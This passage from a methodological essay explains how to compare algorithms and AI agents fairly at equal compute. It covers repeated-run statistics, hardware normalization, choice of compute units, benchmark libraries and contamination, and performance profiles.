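One success in five attempts is compatible with success rates from 0.5% to 72%. At 1 million tokens per attempt, the expected number of tokens needed for a success could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 million to about 200 million. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level.

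Testers can reduce the total number of runs by repeating some tasks more than others. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes repeating each task until the estimate is precise enough, and stopping more cautiously for weak models, where rare successes matter most. In one evaluation of 200 tasks with ten planned runs each, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the runs.

### Best of k costs k runs

Developers often run a system several times and report the best result. This is legitimate if they report the total compute for all k runs next to the score. X's 67% at five attempts took 5 million tokens, so reporting it as a result for 1 million understates the compute by a factor of five.

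Johnson recommends bootstrapping to estimate a best-of-five score. The experimenter pools all the runs and calculates the expected best of five results drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. This makes better use of the data than running batches of five and averaging the best score from each, and the same pool gives estimates for other batch sizes.

Suppose five runs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on a marking scheme, for an average of 0.6. If two scores are drawn at random with replacement, the chance that the higher one is 0.9 is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. The chances that it is 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 or 0.3 are 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, so the expected best of two runs is 0.71. For five runs it is 0.83. The 0.9 came from one lucky batch, and the next batch will probably have a lower best score.

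Johnson adds that the experimenter should separately time work that needs doing only once, such as reading the problem. If an agent uses 1 million tokens per attempt, 200,000 of them on a code summary that all attempts can share, five attempts need 4.2 million tokens rather than 5 million.

### The quantum-annealing dispute

A quantum annealer is a machine built to solve optimisation problems by settling into a state of low energy. Around 2013, researchers disagreed about whether the D-Wave Two, an annealer with about 500 quantum bits, was faster than ordinary computers. In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested it on spin glasses, networks of simulated magnets where the task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. A single run takes microseconds and often fails to find it, so they ran the machine at least 1,000 times on each instance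 and estimated the success rate by comparing the results with the exact answer. They then used the repeated-run formula to calculate the time needed for a 99% chance of success.

Rønnow and colleagues also found that the length of each run could create a false speedup. A very long run solves nearly every small problem on the first try, so the total time hardly rises as the problems grow, and the method seems to scale well. They showed this with two ordinary programs, simulated annealing and a program that imitates the quantum process. The imitation fell further behind as problems grew when both programs used the best run length for each problem size, but it appeared to be catching up when it used a long fixed run at every size.

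The D-Wave Two's shortest possible run was 20 microseconds, longer than the best length for every size tested, which made its growth in running time look better than it was. Simulated annealing still did better on the largest problems. Counting only annealing time, the machine was up to ten times faster on some instances and at least 100 times slower on many others. One group of instances showed signs of a growing advantage for the machine, but the researchers could not rule out that the overlong runs had caused it. They attribute the different result of an earlier comparison to its use of general-purpose software on a single processor core, whereas they used optimised programs on a whole processor.

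This answered the question for one benchmark. *Viewing Vanilla Quantum Annealing Through Spin Glasses* (2017) argues that random problems of this type may have been too simple to show any advantage from quantum annealing, and adds that nobody had yet found a real application where it beat every known classical method.

AI testers face the same trap when they give all agents one token limit. Here are invented success rates for X and Y at three limits:

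| Limit per attempt | X succeeds | X's expected cost | Y succeeds | Y's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 5 million | 2% | 50 million |
| 5 million | 35% | 14.3 million | 50% | 10 million |
| 10 million | 40% | 25 million | 60% | 16.7 million |

With a common limit of 1 million tokens, X appears to need a tenth as many tokens as Y, but with a limit of 5 or 10 million, Y appears to need fewer. If each agent uses its own best limit, X needs 5 million tokens and Y needs 10 million. This is the fair comparison for a user who can choose when to restart.

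### Agents that get stuck

An exponential curve is a poor model for an agent that can get off track and never recover. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, describe this problem using the completion hazard, the chance that a run finishes at its next step if it has not finished yet. An exponential curve has a constant hazard after start-up. If the hazard falls over time, restarting tends to be better, and if success comes late, it is better to continue.

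Suppose that X succeeds within 1 million tokens in 20% of runs and never succeeds in the others, however long they continue. Twenty fresh attempts of 1 million tokens then have a 98.8% chance of at least one success, while one run of 20 million tokens has a 20% chance. An exponential curve through the 20% point would predict 98.8% for the long run too. By contrast, an agent that always needs 1.2 million tokens will always fail if it is restarted every million.

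Real agents show signs of a falling hazard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for GPT-4, now an old model, in the SWE-agent programming system. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated agents' success at different token limits and found that the gains slowed sharply after 150,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues gave agents no feedback, over 90% of runs on four of their five main benchmarks ended because the agent kept repeating the same answer.

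Restarting slow runs can lower success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting failing runs at the right moment would raise success from 44% to 57%, assuming that the policy never restarts a run that is going to succeed. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower success by 7 points. Jain and Vedam tested agents on 19 programming tasks. Restarting after 16 calls seemed to add 2.29 points for one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt, and a second model lost 42.29 points. They then checked 103 cases in which a run was still going, and none had enough data to say with confidence whether to restart or continue.

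The attempts also have to be independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and raise the error rate of the next attempt, so clean restarts do better. A success rate measured on fresh runs therefore overstates how often an agent will succeed when it retries in the same conversation.

A tester can look for stuck runs by plotting −ln(share of runs still unsolved) against tokens. An exponential distribution gives a straight line after the start-up period. If the line flattens, the remaining runs are becoming less likely to solve the task with each additional token. The tester can then estimate the expected running time under several token limits and pick the limit with the lowest. That estimate will be a little too low because the limit was chosen using the same data, so the published figure should come from fresh runs at the chosen limit.

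## Choose a unit of compute and adjust for different machines

A running time measures compute only if the reader knows the machine. *Comparability*, Johnson's 2008 slides, lists the times of one tour-finding program on a random 10,000-city instance as machines improved. The program took 340.2 seconds on a VAX computer from 1990 and 0.57 seconds on an Intel Xeon from 2008, so it ran 597 times as fast. Suppose a new method took 3.4 seconds on the Xeon for the same instance. Compared with the 1990 time, it would look 100 times as fast as the old program, but on the same machine it would take about six times as long.

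### Clock speed predicts running time badly

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. If it determined running time, the last two columns of this table, calculated from Johnson's timings, would match:

| Change of machine | Clock speed multiplied by | Program's speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| VAX, 6 MHz (1990) to SGI, 150 MHz (1993) | 25 | 35 |
| SGI, 150 MHz (1993) to SGI, 400 MHz (2000) | 2.7 | 5.4 |
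| SGI, 400 MHz (2000) to Xeon, 2.6 GHz (2008) | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Johnson puts a question mark beside the VAX's 6 MHz, so the first row is uncertain. In the second row the program sped up twice as much as the clock, and in the third only half as much. Processors differ in how much work they do per cycle, and they lose many cycles waiting for data from memory. A faster clock does little to shorten that wait.

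### The DIMACS calibration code

Around 2000, DIMACS collected results on the travelling salesman problem from researchers who used many different machines. To make the times comparable, DIMACS gave every participant the same calibration code, a C program for a simple and well-known heuristic called the greedy algorithm. The conversion to a common reference machine, or hardware normalization, had three steps:

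1. Run the shared code on your own machine, on random instances with 1,000 to 10 million cities.
2. For an instance with n cities, interpolate between these runs to estimate the shared code's time on your machine, uₙ. Do the same for the reference machine, a 500 MHz Alpha, to get aₙ.
3. Divide your own method's time by the ratio of the two:

normalized time = measured time ÷ (uₙ ÷ aₙ)

Suppose the shared code takes 1 second for 10,000 cities and 4 seconds for 30,000 on your machine, and 2 and 6 seconds on the Alpha. Interpolating for 20,000 cities gives 2.5 seconds on your machine and 4 seconds on the Alpha, a ratio of 0.625. If your method took 100 seconds on a 20,000-city instance, its normalized time is 100 / 0.625 = 160 seconds. The ratio for 10,000 cities would have given 200 seconds, and the ratio for 30,000 cities would have given 150.

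The ratio changes with size because large instances don't fit in a chip's cache, its small store of fast memory. According to Johnson's slides, the shared code on a 196 MHz machine took 0.029 seconds for 1,000 cities, 0.37 for 10,000 and 16 for 100,000. The first tenfold increase in cities made the program take 13 times as long, about as much as theory predicts without memory effects, and the second made it take 43 times as long. DIMACS's *Results Page* notes that the fastest machine on small instances may fall behind others on large ones.

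DIMACS warns that normalized times may be wrong by as much as a factor of two, even with interpolation. If two methods ran on different machines and the errors went in opposite directions, the ratio of their normalized times could be wrong by a factor of four. Normalized times can therefore support a claim that one method is 20 times as fast as another, but not a claim that it is 1.5 times as fast.

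Johnson's guide treats comparison with published times as the least desirable option. It recommends that researchers run the rival's code on their own machine or, if they can't, write a comparable version and check it against the published results. Johnson still prefers a rough conversion of times between machines to none, because it can at least show whether a method might be competitive.

### Prosser's test of rescaled times

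The maximum-clique problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that are all directly connected to one another. For years, researchers working on this problem had timed a standard C program, dfmax, on a few random networks to calculate a conversion factor between machines. They then used that factor to rescale results from earlier papers. Prosser (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique*, tested whether this rescaling was reliable.

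He used three machines, named Cyprus, Fais and Daleview. Cyprus and Fais both ran at 2.4 GHz, but on the largest calibration network dfmax took 5.58 seconds on Cyprus and 13.56 on Fais. *Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem* reports 17.44 seconds on the same network for a 2.2 GHz Pentium IV. Daleview, with a 1.66 GHz Atom chip, took 10.95 seconds, less than Fais or the Pentium IV despite its slower clock.

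The calibration gave a factor of 0.41 for Fais, meaning that 100 seconds on Fais should equal 41 on Cyprus, and 0.50 for Daleview. Prosser then ran two algorithms, MCSa and BBMC, on 21 networks on each machine. They search in the same way, but BBMC stores groups of network members as strings of bits, so that the processor can handle many members at once. Dividing the total time on Cyprus by the total time on each other machine gives the factor that would have been correct:

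| Machine | Factor from dfmax | Correct factor for MCSa | Correct factor for BBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fais | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Daleview | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Errors of this size can reverse a result. On Cyprus, MCSa took 1,098 seconds in total and BBMC took 539, so BBMC was twice as fast. If a researcher runs MCSa on Cyprus but has only published times for BBMC on Daleview, the factor of 0.50 converts BBMC's total of 5,623 seconds to about 2,811, and MCSa appears 2.6 times as fast as BBMC. If another researcher runs BBMC on Cyprus and rescales MCSa's 9,034 seconds on Fais to 3,704, BBMC appears 6.9 times as fast as MCSa.

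One hard network takes up four-fifths of MCSa's time on Fais. Without that network, the correct factor rises from 0.12 to 0.22, still only about half the factor predicted from dfmax.

Prosser also timed Cliquer, another maximum-clique program in C, to check whether the problem came from using a C program to calibrate algorithms written in Java. The correct factors for Cliquer were 0.62 on Fais and 0.26 on Daleview. The dfmax factor overstated Fais's speed for the Java programs and understated it for Cliquer.

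On Daleview, BBMC was slower than MCSa on 18 of the 21 networks. A better calibration program would not have solved this problem, because multiplying both algorithms' times by the same factor can't change which is faster.

Prefect and Prosser (2014) rewrote both algorithms in C++ in a follow-up, *Empirical Algorithmics*. BBMC then had the lower total time on all three machines, and its lead on Cyprus grew from a factor of 2 to 5.3. Prefect and Prosser counted 24 ways to design the comparison, depending on the machines and the language used for each algorithm, and concluded that a researcher could get any result by choosing among them. This evidence comes from one problem. The machines were also very different (Cyprus had 24 times as much cache as the other two), so conversions between similar machines may be more accurate.

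### PassMark scores and a shared machine

For the vehicle-routing challenge of 2021–22, DIMACS adjusted for machine speed with PassMark scores, which are published ratings of processors. In the first phase, teams ran their solvers on their own machines, and the run scripts had to use the score that the organisers had listed for each machine. Organisers can use such scores to set shorter time limits on faster machines. If a machine that scores 2,000 gets an hour, one that scores 3,000 gets 40 minutes.

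PassMark's tests are general and unrelated to vehicle routing, so they are probably a cruder guide than a calibration code for the same kind of problem, and Prosser's results show that even such a code can be far off. For the second phase, the eight finalists installed their solvers on DIMACS's own machines. The solver AILS-II rose from sixth to third among the eight, but the instances also changed, so we can't tell whether the PassMark adjustment had lowered its earlier rank.

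Hooker considered differences between machines the least serious obstacle to a fair comparison. He is right when one researcher can run all the programs on a single machine, which removes most of the problem. Differences in programming remain, and changing the language alone raised BBMC's lead from 2 to 5.3. But when a researcher has only published times from somebody else's machine, hardware can be as serious an obstacle as programming.

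### Counting operations instead of seconds

An experimenter can avoid machine differences by counting operations, such as comparisons or calls to the program's main subroutine. Johnson warns in his slides that these counts may not track running time closely in complicated algorithms, and that they may not help in comparing algorithms that take different approaches.

Prosser's data show both problems. MCSa and BBMC take exactly the same number of search steps on every network, so comparing steps would show no difference between them. But on one network, where each takes 198 million steps, MCSa needs 2,888 seconds and BBMC needs 1,421. On another, where each takes 2.85 million steps, BBMC is almost seven times as fast.

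The time per step also depends on the instance. MCSa takes about 15 microseconds per step on the first network and about 1,300 on the second. A variant called MCSb does extra work at each step so that it can abandon hopeless branches sooner. On the second network it takes 11% fewer steps than MCSa but 9% more time.

Johnson therefore asks researchers to report running times, memory use and counts of key operations, along with details of the machine and how long it takes to run a calibration code.

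### FLOP and GPU-hours

Few developers publish the number of FLOP in their training runs, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Peak speed is what a chip could reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait. Utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

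Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days. The peak speed of an H100 is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 30 days are 2.59 million seconds. At a utilization of 40%, this gives:

10,000 × 2.59 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30% utilization the run uses 0.77 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it uses 1.28 × 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and the run crosses that threshold at about 39% utilization. An outsider who knows the exact number of chips and the exact dates, but can only place utilization between 30% and 50%, can't tell whether the run is above the threshold.

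The peak also depends on the number format. The figure of 9.9 × 10^14 is for numbers stored in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers the H100 does about twice as many operations per second, and with 32-bit numbers about a fifteenth as many. An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, so equal FLOP counts in different formats don't represent equal amounts of work. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit peak of twice 9.9 × 10^14, which assumes that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. Using that peak in the formula would give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run.

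An estimate based on the model itself doesn't require knowing utilization. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the active ones count. If the two estimates disagree by much, one of the inputs is wrong or the developer also used the chips for something else.

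A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the example run used 7.2 million GPU-hours. This figure is easy to check against a bill, but it can't be converted to FLOP without knowing the type of chip. The older A100 has a 16-bit peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the same number of A100-hours at the same utilization would perform only 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

No single factor converts A100-hours into H100-hours, for much the same reason that Prosser's factors failed. The H100's peak arithmetic speed is about 3.2 times the A100's, but it moves data to and from memory only about 1.6 times as fast as the 80 GB A100. Arithmetic usually limits training, while memory speed often limits generating text one token at a time. A factor measured on training will therefore tend to overstate how much faster the H100 generates text. A tester who must convert should time the same workload on both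 chips.

### Tokens and weighted tokens

Token counts don't depend on the hardware. Within one model, generating twice as many output tokens takes about twice as much compute, although each token takes somewhat more when the model has to read back a long text.

Giving different models the same number of tokens does not give them the same compute. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so the same page may be 1,000 tokens for one and 1,300 for another. The compute per token differs far more. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, so 10 million tokens take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP for a model with 20 billion active parameters and ten times that for a model with 200 billion. At equal compute, the larger model gets only 1 million tokens.

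Input and output tokens also need to be counted separately. At each step, an agent normally reads everything it has written so far. If it takes 50 steps and writes 2,000 tokens at each, it writes 100,000 tokens but reads 2.45 million, not counting its instructions and tool output. Its measured usage is 100,000 tokens if the tester counts only output, but 2.55 million if the tester adds input and output.

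Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, use a weighted count. In their system, a language model rewrites programs that solve mathematical problems, along with the prompts that guide the rewriting. They compared it with a fixed method, giving each a budget of 10 million equivalent tokens:

equivalent tokens = output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens

The formula counts each input token as a quarter of an output token because that was the ratio of the prices paid. By the formula, the 50-step agent uses about 712,000 equivalent tokens.

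The weight given to input tokens can change which method appears to use less compute. Suppose one method reads 20 million tokens and writes 1 million, while another reads 4 million and writes 4 million. If an input token counts as a quarter of an output token, the first method uses the equivalent of 6 million output tokens and the second uses 5 million. If it counts as a tenth, the first uses 3 million and the second 4.4 million. A tenth is plausible because many providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed in an earlier step. A tester should therefore report input, repeated input and output separately, and check whether the ranking holds under other plausible weights.

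### Price and energy

Price can be used to compare models of different sizes, and even a model with a human expert, as Erol and colleagues do. But price can change while the compute stays the same. The 30-day training run costs $14.4 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and $21.6 million at $3. Providers may also sell below cost to win customers. Using fixed prices, as Zhang and colleagues do, keeps such changes out of a comparison, but a budget then measures token use at those prices rather than what a user would pay today.

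Energy use affects running costs and the demand on power grids. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 7.2 million GPU-hours at full power would take about 5 gigawatt-hours. Cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers add to that. A newer chip may do the same calculation with much less energy, so you can't tell from energy use whether an algorithm has become more efficient unless the hardware stays the same.

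### Which unit suits which claim

| Unit | Claim it suits | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Which method is faster on a particular machine | Choose a machine that favours one's own method |
| FLOP | The size of a training run, or an efficiency gain across different chips | Choose whichever of peak and achieved speed gives the better figure, or leave out part of the work |
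| GPU-hours | The hardware a project needs, for one type of chip | Switch to a faster chip and present the saving as a better algorithm |
| Tokens | How one model's score rises with its budget | Use a larger model, which does more work per token |
| Weighted tokens | Which of several methods using the same model is cheaper | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
| Price | What a customer gets for a given sum | Sell below cost during the test, or quote a temporary discount |
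| Energy | Running costs and demand on the grid | Count the chips and leave out the cooling |

When a system uses several kinds of compute, a single unit leaves some of it out. Liu and colleagues count the tokens used to write programs, but running the programs also takes processor time. One of their problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The best program for it tries new starting points for 280 seconds. A faster processor would try more of them in that time and might find a better arrangement, with the same token count. Stopping after a fixed number of starting points would remove this dependence on the machine, and the experimenters could then report the processor time alongside the tokens.

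## Choose the test problems and combine the results

A tester who has settled the budget and the unit of compute still has to choose the problems, and this choice can decide which method wins. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, ran eight vehicle-routing programs on the same machine and measured how far their routes exceeded the best known length. One program, HGS-CVRP, evolves a whole population of solutions. Another, AILS-II, keeps refining a single one. Their average gaps were:

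| Instances | Time limit | HGS-CVRP | AILS-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with 100 customers | 1 minute | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| 50 with 100 to 329 customers | 10 minutes | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 50 with 330 to 1,000 customers | 10 minutes | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| 100 with 1,000 to 10,000 customers | 2 hours | 1.36% | 0.07% |

If a tester pools the first three rows, HGS-CVRP has about half the average gap of AILS-II, because the smallest instances outnumber the rest by a hundred to one. Adding the hundred largest instances puts AILS-II ahead. HGS-CVRP is also at a disadvantage in the last row, because its developers calibrated it for at most 1,000 customers and Queiroga and colleagues ran every program with its default settings.

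### What instance libraries provide

An instance library is a fixed, public collection of instances that researchers use to compare methods. Gerhard Reinelt published TSPLIB, for the travelling salesman problem, in 1991. MIPLIB appeared in 1992 and contains mixed-integer programs, which are like linear programs except that some quantities, such as the number of trucks to buy, must be whole numbers. CVRPLib contains vehicle routing instances.

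Anyone can download a library instance and repeat a published test on it, which nobody could do with Karmarkar's undisclosed problems. Libraries also keep the best known value for each instance, so researchers can calculate a gap without proving their own bound. CVRPLib stores the solutions too and checks the length of any new one researchers submit.

Maintainers have to renew a library as methods improve. MIPLIB had new editions in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017, and if a paper gives the edition, readers can tell exactly which instances it used. MIPLIB's maintainers also label each instance as easy, hard or open. A standard solver can finish an easy instance within about an hour, and nobody has solved an open one.

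### How the XL set replaced the X set

Vehicle routing shows how a library of test problems becomes less useful over time. In 2014, Eduardo Uchoa and colleagues judged the existing sets too easy, too artificial or too uniform, and made the X set of 100 instances with up to 1,000 customers. By 2026, researchers had proved optimal solutions for 61 of the 100, and nobody had improved the best known solution for any of the other 39 since June 2021. Queiroga and colleagues report that most of those 39 solutions are widely believed to be optimal too. On the smaller half of the instances, the best programs now come so close to the optimum that their results differ little.

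Two sets of larger instances existed, but they had only 30 instances between them. None had between 1,001 and 2,999 customers, and in all of them each customer ordered one to three units. The new XL set has 100 instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. Its makers placed the customers on a grid and varied four attributes:

- the position of the depot (three options)
- the layout of the customers (three)
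- the pattern of demand (seven)
- the average number of stops on a route (seven ranges, from 3–5 up to 50–200)

These attributes allow 441 combinations, so the set covers every option but not every combination of them.

In August 2025, CVRPLib announced a 30-day contest and published the program that generates the instances so that teams could practise on similar ones. It kept the official instances secret until the contest opened on 12 January 2026, and the organisers, who had seen them, could not compete. During the contest, the site showed the length of each new record but withheld the routes so that no team could start from another team's solution.

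The organisers set the first records by giving each of the eight programs 60 two-hour runs per instance. AILS-II set 93 of these records, so its 0.07% gap in the table mostly compares its average run with its own best run. Teams later submitted 1,932 improvements and beat the first record on 99 of the 100 instances. The final records are on average 0.085% shorter, so AILS-II's gap to them is about 0.16%, more than double the gap in the table.

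The contest had no compute limit, so its ranking is not a comparison of methods at equal compute. The winning team, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, used about 117 years of processor time and held 51 of the final records. A researcher working alone used 239 hours and held four. Queiroga and colleagues warn against treating the final solutions as the output of one algorithm under a fixed budget. The solutions are useful as reference points for later tests that fix a budget. The winning team and the third-placed team both used language models to redesign parts of AILS-II.

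### How problems and methods select each other

Hooker described a bias that a library of test problems can have even if everyone involved is honest. Test problems usually first appear in a paper about a new algorithm, and the paper would probably not exist if the algorithm had done badly on them. Libraries therefore accumulate problems that existing methods handle well. A later method with different strengths does poorly on these problems, so its inventor is less likely to think it a success and journals are less likely to publish it. Over time, the accepted methods come to fit the library's problems.

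Generating instances from a list of attributes, as the makers of the XL set did, avoids the first half of this process. Hooker saw a different weakness in random problems: they generally don't resemble real ones. His example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value. Practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty because they have structures that almost never arise by chance. He would instead use generators for controlled experiments, changing one characteristic at a time to find out what makes a method slow.

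Evidence that a library can shape methods comes from McCreesh, Prosser and colleagues, in *On Maximum Weight Clique Algorithms, and How They Are Evaluated*. In the weighted version of the maximum-clique problem, each member of the network has a weight, and the aim is to find the fully connected group with the largest total weight. Researchers had few weighted instances, so they took the standard unweighted networks and gave member number i this weight:

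weight = (remainder of i ÷ 200) + 1

Wayne Pullan, who popularised the rule, said he chose 200 because it gave problems that were reasonably difficult for his own program. Many later papers tested their solvers only on these problems.

McCreesh and colleagues varied the weights on random networks with 70 members. With weights from 1 to 70, a solver did best when it considered members in order of weight. With weights from 50 to 119, it did much better ordering them by number of connections. A more elaborate technique for discarding hopeless branches of the search helped when weights ranged from 5 to 200, but a simpler technique was faster when every weight was above 100. Most of the solvers they examined ordered members mainly by weight, which suits the 200 rule.

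They then collected instances with meaningful weights, from kidney exchanges, auctions, graph colouring, error-correcting codes and the assessment of university research. They expected each family to need its own solver, but one little-known algorithm, in their own implementation, was consistently the best on all of them and on the old instances too. The rule had influenced design choices, but the best of these solvers was the same with or without it. The kidney instances showed a bigger problem with comparing only clique solvers, because general integer-programming software solved each of these instances in under a second, far faster than any clique solver.

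Johnson criticizes the "millisecond testbed", where the instances are so small that every reasonable algorithm finishes almost at once and the differences in time mean nothing. Johnson also criticizes the "already-solved testbed", which contains only instances with a known optimum. People mostly need heuristics for instances that nobody can solve exactly, and a method may behave differently on those. Johnson also warns researchers against losing their code and data. McCreesh and colleagues had to write a program to reconstruct fifteen published instances from coding theory that were no longer easy to find.

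### How AI benchmarks wear out

AI benchmarks have the same problems as instance libraries, plus one that heuristics rarely have. A model may have read the answers.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in public software projects. A system passes a task if its fix passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*).

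These two faults make each other worse. Suppose 10 out of 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct fix except the original programmer's. A perfect programmer who has never seen the original fixes would score about 90%. A model that has memorised them could score 100%, so the last ten points would measure memorisation.

Models solved FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, within fourteen months of its launch. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. By contrast, the X set was still yielding new records seven years after its creation.

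A saturated benchmark is still useful for measuring efficiency. If several systems can score 90%, a tester can fix that as the target and compare the tokens each one needs. Contamination makes this comparison unreliable too, because a model that remembers an answer needs very few tokens to write it down.

Some AI benchmarks also reverse Hooker's selection effect by admitting problems that existing systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam discarded candidate questions that several leading models could answer. This keeps a benchmark hard for longer, but it puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage. Suppose that systems A and B each solve 100 of 200 candidate tasks, with 50 in common. If the benchmark consists of the 100 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set.

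### Which library practices carry over

Version numbers carry over without difficulty. A score should name the version of the benchmark, and when a new version appears, testers should run a few older systems on both versions so that readers can tell a harder test from a weaker system. (Some researchers also use statistical scales to join several benchmarks, which a later section covers.)

Retirement rules carry over too, but removing each task as soon as the leading system solves it puts that system at a disadvantage, just as the filter did with A. It is safer to retire a task only when nearly every system solves it, and to fix that threshold before seeing the results. Testers should remove a faulty task as soon as somebody finds the fault, then recalculate the old scores without it.

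Generators work for tasks that a program can both create and check, such as puzzles, planning problems and some kinds of mathematics. They can't produce realistic faults in large software projects, and Hooker's warning about random problems applies to what they do produce. For realistic tasks, the closest substitute for a generator is to keep collecting new real-world examples.

Hidden instances are more useful in AI than in operations research, but also harder to keep hidden. Testers usually have to send the questions to a model on its developer's servers, so the developer could record them. Sometimes the developer already has them. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see much of it, apart from a set held back for checking. CVRPLib is stricter, because it excludes its own organisers. Hidden tests are also harder to audit, because outsiders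 can't read them to find faults.

The permanent open library of test problems is the practice that conflicts most with AI testing. TSPLIB can stay public for decades because another researcher could easily catch a solver with stored answers by reading its code or running it on a new instance of the same kind. Public AI tasks spread to web pages that later end up in training data, and nobody can inspect a large model's parameters for a memorised answer.

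One compromise, suggested by CVRPLib's contest, is to keep each batch of tasks secret until its first use and publish it afterwards. Outsiders can then look for faults in the published batch while rankings use the next one. This requires a steady supply of new tasks. A generator can produce routing instances with almost no effort, but mathematicians have to write research-level problems by hand.

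When only a public benchmark is available, testers can look for contamination by comparing tasks written before and after a model's training data ends. Suppose a model scores 60% on the older tasks and 45% on the newer ones. The newer tasks may be harder, so testers also need a model whose training data ended before either set existed. If that model scores 40% on both sets, the first model's training data probably included some of the older tasks.

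### Performance profiles

The finished runs give a table of the compute each method used on each task, with gaps where a method failed. Dolan and Moré (2001) explain in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* why the obvious ways to summarise such a table mislead. A few very hard tasks can dominate an average or a total, and failed runs have no compute figure to include. Leaving out every task on which some method failed penalises the most reliable methods, and assigning a penalty for each failure means choosing its size arbitrarily. Counting how often each method comes first avoids these problems but ignores the size of each win.

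Their alternative, the performance profile, starts by dividing each cost by the lowest cost that any method achieved on the same task:

r(task, method) = method's cost on the task ÷ lowest cost of any method on the task

The profile then gives, for each factor τ of 1 or more, the share of tasks on which the method came within that factor of the cheapest:

P(τ) = number of tasks with r(task, method) ≤ τ ÷ number of tasks

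A failed run gets a larger ratio than any successful run, so it counts against the method and no penalty in tokens or seconds is needed. At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of tasks on which the method used the least compute. For very large τ, it levels off at the share of tasks the method solved.

A performance profile shows only how programs compare on the problems tested. Dolan and Moré compared four programs on problems of control and parameter estimation. LOQO was fastest on 61% of the problems, MINOS was the best choice for a user who wanted to solve 75% of them efficiently, and SNOPT was the most reliable, solving over 90%. When they added other kinds of problem, LOQO solved the largest share within any given factor of the fastest time. They attribute the change partly to the new problems, many of which had far more freely adjustable variables than MINOS and SNOPT were designed for.

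### A third method can reverse the ranking

A profile measures every method against the cheapest one on each task, so its curves depend on which methods the tester includes. Suppose that three AI systems solve three tasks at these costs, in millions of tokens:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

Without C, A is within a factor of two of the lowest token count on task 1 only, and B is on tasks 2 and 3, so B leads by 2 to 1. Adding C reverses the order, even though the results for A and B stay the same. C uses the fewest tokens on tasks 2 and 3, and B needs five times as many there, so B is no longer within a factor of two on any task. A still is on task 1, so A leads B by 1 to 0. With a factor of five, B is within range on all three tasks and A on only one, so B leads again. The reversal therefore also depends on which part of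 the curves a reader looks at.

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found that removing one program from a performance profile can reverse the order of two others. They timed three programs on 207 least-squares problems, which involve fitting a model to data. The program ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%. The third program, mi35, had the lowest curve for every factor up to five and looked like the worst of the three. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was better than diag for every factor up to ten.

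They conclude that a profile of several methods can identify the best one over a chosen range of factors but can't reliably rank the others. They suggest removing the best method, redrawing the profiles, and repeating until two methods are left. A tester can also draw a separate profile for each pair of methods, but the results may not form a ranking. For example, if A, B and C need 1, 2 and 3 units of compute on one task, 2, 3 and 1 on a second, and 3, 1 and 2 on a third, then A needs less compute than B on two tasks, B needs less than C on two, and C needs less than A on two.

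This matters for AI leaderboards, which often add new models. A developer could also change the order of two rivals by adding a specialised system that needs very little compute on some of the tasks.

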